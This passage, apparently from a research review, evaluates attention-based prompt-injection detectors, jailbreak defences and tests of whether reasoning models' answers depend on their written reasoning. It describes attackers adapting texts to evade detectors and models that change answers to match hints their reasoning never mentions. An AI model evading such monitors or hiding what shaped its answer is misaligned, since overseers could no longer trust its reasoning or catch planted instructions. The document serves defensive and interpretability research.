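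DETAM is the stronger evidence that attention to the request matters because its reductions are large, but its published equations don't match its explanation. As written, the selection rule picks heads that favoured the surrounding text more when the model refused than when it complied. The boost multiplies mask entries that are normally zero for visible tokens, so it would have no effect. The code presumably differs from the equations. Applying an equal boost to a control segment, as in the causal tests described earlier, would also strengthen the evidence.

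### False alarms, access and adaptive attackers

Even a small false-alarm rate is a problem for agents because they read so many documents. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool results and a task involves 50 of them, about 39% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Neither October 2026 evaluation reports error rates at a fixed threshold. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) argues that AUROC alone can't establish that a detector works, and measures Attention Tracker's false alarms and misses separately. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tests attention tracking and reports the false-alarm rate for the harmless document it flagged most often. This is a useful standard because the average rate can be low even if the detector nearly always blocks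 one ordinary page.

An attacker who knows about the detector may also try to evade it. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, some texts designed to evade Attention Tracker succeeded, and all of those that did also made the model give the attacker's answer. This counts against the idea that a successful injection must leave a low focus score. *PIShield* reports that its residual-stream probe still missed few attacks in a similar test. *AttnTrace* (2025), which uses attention to trace a harmful output back to the text responsible, reports that it was difficult to reduce attention to the planted text enough to escape attribution while keeping the attack effective. The PIShield and AttnTrace results come from the methods' own developers, so independent tests would be more convincing.

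| Method | False alarms or cost to ordinary use | Access needed | Evidence on adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Depends on a threshold that may not transfer | Attention weights at the last prompt token | Some attacks evaded it |
| AttnDA | No error rates at a fixed threshold | The same weights, plus labelled examples from the intended use | No attacks aimed at AttnDA itself |
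| HIPO | With a safety prompt, refusals of harmless requests rose from 7.6% to 8.6% | Ability to retrain the model | Existing jailbreak collections |
| Thinking Intervention | A longer safety sentence cut answers to harmless requests by over 10 points | Ability to insert text into the reasoning | Fixed sets of harmful requests |
| Attention Sharpening | Preference rate fell from 83.2% to 80.7% | Ability to change the attention calculation | One kind of attack, which succeeded 23% of the time at the strongest setting and 42% without the defence |
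| DETAM | Favourable over-defence results, according to its developers | Control of selected heads, plus a model to find the core request | 200 jailbreaks from a separate collection, not aimed at DETAM |

The detectors use extra memory mainly because they rely on eager attention, which raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 GB in Kawasaki and Lee's test with 2,048 tokens. The detectors need only the last row of each attention matrix, so better code could avoid most of this increase. Hung and colleagues suggest that developers of closed models could publish the focus score without revealing the weights. Customers could then monitor their own agents, but attackers could also use the score to test their texts.

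## Measuring how far an answer rests on the model's own reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, often thousands of tokens, before they answer. Overseers read this text for signs that a model is cheating or following a planted instruction, but the text is informative about the answer only if the answer depends on it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure in which a model changes its answer to match a misleading hint added to the prompt, while its written reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint.

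*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) distinguishes tests of whether the answer depends on the reasoning from tests of whether the reasoning discloses what in the prompt affected the answer. Attention from the answer to the reasoning is mainly relevant to dependence. Sound reasoning followed by a matching answer does not prove that the answer depends on the reasoning. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that the model may have taken the answer straight from the question and ignored the steps it wrote.

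### Recording attention from the answer

The reasoning and the answer are both part of the model's own output, so a plot of the prompt share can't separate them. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) therefore divided the context into six segments: the first token, the question with its instructions, the marker that opens the reasoning, the reasoning, the marker that closes it, and the answer. They calculated the answer's attention mass on each segment.

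The reasoning would be expected to receive a large share of the attention because of its length alone. Suppose the question has 100 tokens, the reasoning 4,000 and the answer so far 50. A head that attends equally to every token gives the reasoning 96% of its attention and the question 2%. Nearness has a similar effect. A head that attends equally to the last 500 tokens and ignores the rest gives the reasoning 90% and the question nothing. Neither head's attention depends on the content of the tokens. Zhang and colleagues found several heads like the first one in early layers, which spread their attention almost evenly over the reasoning.

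One control is to shuffle the sentences of the reasoning, which keeps its length the same. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, compared attention to real and shuffled reasoning on 50 examples per task. When a DeepSeek R1 model judged the sentiment of film reviews, their attention score was 26% for the real reasoning and 7% for the shuffled version. For Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic problems, both scores were 23%, so attention seemed not to depend on sentence order. However, shuffling also moves the concluding sentence, which normally comes just before the answer. Some of the gap in the R1 model may come from the answer attending to the conclusion in that position.

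Some researchers treat a model's attention to its reasoning as a measure of how much the answer depends on that reasoning. *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026) defines "decision faithfulness" as how strongly a head attends from the final prediction to the reasoning. The driving models in the first section show why this is risky. They attended to their own output almost equally in two tasks, but removing the reasoning had a large effect in only one.

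### Answers that follow the reasoning step by step

Zhang and colleagues studied three small models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 model, a process called distillation. They first compared the models' accuracy with and without reasoning on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. To suppress the reasoning, they filled it in with a single sentence, written in the model's voice, stating that it had finished thinking. Choosing the most likely token at each step, R1-Llama-8B scored 94.1% with reasoning and 77.5% without it, R1-Qwen-7B scored 95.4% and 84.8%, and R1-Qwen-1.5B scored 95.6% and 86.8%.

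The reasoning clearly helps, but the models could solve most of these problems without it. The researchers had excluded problems on which a model ran out of tokens or broke the required format. In their main runs, this left 355 of the 500 problems for R1-Llama-8B, probably the easier ones. The prompt also told the models to reason step by step, so they could still do some reasoning in the answer itself.

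Answer tokens attended most to the answer itself, substantially to the reasoning and relatively little to the question, averaged over all heads and layers. Basu and Chakraborty report a very different split for R1-Qwen-1.5B, with 29% of attention on the reasoning and 71% on the question. Their figures cover only the final answer token on 15 arithmetic problems. If they counted the first token as part of the question, an attention sink there could explain much of the difference.

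The ten heads that attended most to the reasoning were mainly in the middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16 of R1-Llama-8B. Zhang and colleagues plotted a heatmap of one of these heads from each model. The head attended to the start of the reasoning when the answer began and moved forward through the reasoning as the answer progressed, forming a diagonal line on the heatmap. The line often ended near a word such as "wait", where the model had finished one solution and begun to check it.

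Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, tested whether this pattern goes with correct answers. For each answer token $i$, they rescaled its weights on the reasoning to add up to one and calculated their average position,

$$y_i = \sum_{j \in \text{reasoning}} \frac{j}{T}\,\tilde a_{ij},$$

where $T$ is the length of the reasoning, $j$ counts its tokens from the start and $\tilde a_{ij}$ is the rescaled weight. Three people then judged whether the focus moved forward and kept returning to key steps in 200 solutions by R1-Llama-8B to school-level arithmetic problems. Leaving out three solutions on which they disagreed, 159 of 171 correct solutions had the pattern, but only 3 of 26 incorrect ones did.

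This is a strong association with correctness, but it does not show that the answer depends on the reasoning. A model that settled on its answer early and then wrote out the same solution twice would probably produce the same diagonal. Because of the rescaling, the average position also does not show how much attention the reasoning received.

Chen and colleagues also used the pattern to choose examples for steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal state to push it towards the behaviour in those examples. At best, this raised R1-Llama-8B's accuracy from 85.8% to 88.4%. The same steering method without the attention criterion reached 87.5%, so choosing examples by attention added only 0.9 points. The vectors could have improved accuracy without changing how the model used its reasoning to answer.

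### A plausible explanation and a causal check

Zhang and colleagues suggest using these heads to find the source of a mistake. In one example, R1-Qwen-1.5B had to simplify an expression and write it as $Ar^2 + Br + C$. The correct answer was $6r^2 - 4r - 24$, but the model wrote "C is 0" in its reasoning and lost the constant. One head attended strongly from those words to an earlier remark that $0r^3$ is zero and can be ignored. The researchers concluded that the model had confused the constant with the cubic term, which was zero.

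The model's reasoning suggests a simpler explanation. The model had already dropped the −24 when it combined the terms, before the remark about $0r^3$, and had then written the simplified expression as $6r^2 - 4r$. That expression has no constant term, so "C is 0" follows from it, and the highlighted remark may have played no part. Putting the −24 back into the combined expression and letting the model continue would test whether it did.

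For a causal check, the team used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. They wrote pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether 5 or 6 is the number of sides of a pentagon or of a hexagon. They then moved the vector at the word in the reasoning that stated the answer from one run to the other. The effect on the gap $D$ between the scores of the two possible answers was

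$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{original}}}{D_{\text{other}} - D_{\text{original}}},$$

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it reproduces the other run. In the example they show, the effect reached about 0.5. If the two runs favour their answers equally strongly, with gaps of 4 and −4, an effect of 0.5 produces a gap of zero. That is a tie, so it takes a slightly larger effect to flip the answer. The pattern across layers held over 59, 67 and 22 pairs for the three models. The patch lost its effect in the middle layers, where patching the last answer tokens began to work, so the information probably moved from the reasoning to the answer there.

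This is good evidence that an answer can take its conclusion from the reasoning. It doesn't show that the conclusion depended on the earlier steps, because the patched word already stated the result. It also doesn't show whether the answer used the written word or something else in the vector. As *CASE* (2026) points out, the question influences the vectors at the reasoning tokens, so the model may get the question's content by attending to the reasoning. Feeding the model the same reasoning text without the question, so that it recomputes the vectors, would separate the effect of the written words from that of the question's content carried in the vectors.

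### Sentences that later reasoning attends to

An answer may also depend on a sentence thousands of tokens earlier that shaped the rest of the reasoning. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for such sentences in 20 responses by a 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 model. The responses were one correct and one incorrect attempt at each of ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

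For each attention head, the researchers averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences. They then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread this attention fairly evenly, but some, which the researchers call receiver heads, concentrated it on a few sentences. The same heads tended to concentrate their attention on different problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between two halves of the data. Sentences that made plans, expressed doubt or checked earlier work received the most attention from these heads, and calculations received little.

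To test whether those sentences mattered, the team resampled the reasoning. They cut it off just before a sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and compared the results with 100 continuations that kept the sentence. They counted only replacement sentences that differed in meaning from the original. The attention a sentence got from receiver heads had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences, and the correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 cases. Attention is therefore some indication of influence, but a ranking based on it would often be wrong.

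They also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed. These changes correlated with the resampling results at 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Perfect agreement would be surprising, since blocking leaves the later text in place and resampling rewrites it. The researchers acknowledge that blocking puts the model in an unfamiliar situation.

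A separate test removed whole heads. Accuracy on 32 problems fell from 64.1% to 27.7% without the 512 strongest receiver heads, and to 37.3% without 512 other heads from the same layers. When 256 heads were removed, accuracy was 48.8% without receiver heads and 52.7% without the others, a difference too small to tell the two groups apart. Receiver heads seem somewhat more important than other heads, but this doesn't establish that the sentences they attend to are more important than other sentences.

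A sentence's position can affect its attention score. The sentences soon after an early sentence have few others to attend to, and a late sentence is closer on average to the sentences that follow it. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that these effects explained their results, but their only correction was to ignore pairs of sentences that were close together.

The team repeated part of the work on R1-Llama-8B and found that the same types of sentence ranked highest. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the most attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention from the top heads as in the base model without reasoning training, but the Llama models showed no such difference. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) has since used receiver heads to pick out sentences in a 7-billion-parameter R1 model. It treats a high score as identifying an influential sentence, which a correlation of about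 0.2 only weakly supports.

### Removing text or removing attention

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (June 2026), Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues compared attention directly with methods that remove text. They divided each context into units. For mathematics problems, a unit was a sentence of the question or a block of output between blank lines, and they merged blocks where necessary to keep the reasoning to at most 100 units.

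The paper's main method, AttriCoT, deletes one unit at a time and measures how the average log-probability of the tokens in every later unit changes. It then fits a linear model in which each earlier unit, if present, adds a fixed amount to that log-probability, and uses these amounts as importance scores. The rest of the text stays fixed, so each score describes a unit's influence on the text the model actually wrote.

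They also tried a cheaper version that leaves the text alone and changes the attention in a single layer. It sets the weights on a unit to zero and rescales the others, so a head's output before the final matrix becomes

$$\sum_{j \notin \text{unit}} \frac{a_{ij}}{1-M}\,v_j,$$

where $M$ is the head's attention mass on the unit. If $M$ is 0.2, every other weight grows by a quarter. The method then passes the result through that layer's feedforward network and directly to the output, skipping any later layers. Like lazy blocking, this tests only the direct path, here through a single layer.

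To judge the methods, Wei and colleagues removed the units that each method ranked highest and measured the fall in the average log-probability of a later unit $y$:

$$D(k) = \frac{1}{|y|}\Big[\log p(y \mid \text{all earlier units}) - \log p(y \mid \text{earlier units without the top } k)\Big].$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$. Plotting $D(k)$ while removing up to 20% of the earlier units gives a perturbation curve. If a method has found the units that matter, the curve rises quickly and the area under it is large. The table shows this area for school-level arithmetic problems. The last two rows use the best version for each model.

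| Method | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen-14B | R1-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Sentence masking from *Thought Anchors*, adapted | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Asking a language model to rank the units | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Changing attention in one layer | 107.1 | 111.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

The attention method achieved 35% to 51% of AttriCoT's area, and in three of the four models it did worse than asking a language model. The researchers tried five layers per model and reported the best result, which favors the attention method. In R1-Qwen-14B, the area without extra training ranged from 49.1 to 87.4 depending on the layer.

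The comparison also favours AttriCoT because the curve tests a ranking by deleting text, which is how AttriCoT produces its ranking. The adapted masking method deletes text too. The result is stronger evidence against a crude shortcut that uses one layer's attention than against attention in general. A method such as AT2, which learns how much each head matters, might have done better.

AttriCoT's scores also show how reliance on the question changes over the course of the output. The average importance of a unit of the question, relative to all earlier units, was high at the start and then fell. It rose again to a peak between about 50% and 80% of the way through, and the peak came later on harder problems. Wei and colleagues think the models return to the question to check a result, but have not yet tested this. A steady decline in attention to the prompt could hide such a return.

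### An unneeded explanation and an early plan

Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of the reasoning at a time. In one example, GPT-5.4 had to judge a review that called a film "very, very slow". It wrote five steps and answered "negative". The answer stayed the same when any one step was deleted, and any single step was enough to produce it.

GPT-5.4's attention weights are not public, but suppose an open model behaved the same way. When it writes "negative", 70% of its attention is on its reasoning, and it gives the word a probability of 0.99. Without the reasoning, the probability is 0.98. The log-probability differs by only 0.01, so removing the reasoning would almost certainly not change the answer, even though the reasoning received most of the attention. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a related pattern, in which models keep writing after a probe can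 already detect a confident answer in their internal state.

Even if deleting the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, the model may not be ignoring its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its reasoning from whether the reasoning constrains what it writes next. Deleting text tests the first, and inserting an error tests the second. If the researcher changed the steps to praise the film and the answer became "positive", the model would not need the reasoning for this review, but the reasoning could still change its answer.

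*Thought Anchors* gives an example of the opposite case. The model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first got 20 by counting four binary digits for each hexadecimal digit, which wrongly included a leading zero. In sentence 13, it proposed converting the number to decimal instead. It calculated 419,430, which lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$, and reached the correct answer of 19 in sentence 41.

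When Bogdan and colleagues resampled from sentence 13, accuracy was much higher with the sentence than without it. Of five alternative sentences they list, three led to a wrong answer. Deleting sentence 13 and keeping the rest would probably not change the answer, because once "19 bits" is in the text, the model can copy it without attending to sentence 13. Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence 13 also misses the sentence's importance, because the model has not done the calculation yet.

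| Test | Step in the film review | Sentence 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from the answer | Can be high | Can be low |
| Delete the sentence and keep the later text | Same answer | Probably the same answer |
| Force an answer right after the sentence | Same answer | Still wrong |
| Replace the sentence and rewrite everything after it | Same answer expected | Accuracy changes sharply |

Resampling separates the two cases because it lets a changed sentence affect the text that follows. *Thought Branches* (2025), by some of the same researchers, extends this by resampling a sentence repeatedly to measure its resilience.

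The same problem affects Basu and Chakraborty's broader conclusions. Kimi-K2.5 got 2% of arithmetic problems right when it had to answer directly and 96% when it could reason first. Deleting one sentence of that reasoning changed only 1.4% of its answers, so Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the particular steps are interchangeable. But a deleted step's result may still have reached the answer through later sentences that repeated it.

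They argue that backup routes can't explain the lowest figures because a rate of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer, but two can be enough. If each route is sufficient, deleting one sentence always leaves the other intact, and the rate is zero.

### What attention adds to editing the reasoning

Measuring attention takes much less compute than resampling. Resampling every sentence of an average response in *Thought Anchors* would take over 14,000 continuations, whereas one replay of the response gives the attention between all pairs of sentences. Researchers can use attention to choose which sentences to resample. Because attention correlates weakly with influence, they should also resample some sentences at random to estimate how many important ones the attention scores miss.

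Attention can also help explain the result of an edit. Suppose a researcher changes "thirty" to "fourteen" in the support assistant's reasoning, and the answer still gives the return date for thirty days. The edit alone doesn't show why the answer stayed the same. If some heads attend to the original policy just before the assistant writes the date, the assistant may have taken the figure from there. If they attend to a later sentence in which the assistant corrected the figure, it may have used that correction. Blocking attention to each passage in turn would show which explanation is right.

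Attention measurements can also help find influences that the reasoning leaves out. If the answer attends strongly to a hint that the reasoning never mentions, an overseer has a reason to remove the hint and run the model again. Even if attention to the hint is low, the hint may have influenced the answer, since the reasoning tokens may have picked up information from it earlier. With a closed model, outsiders have to rely on editing and removing text, which Basu and Chakraborty did for one or two dollars per model and task.
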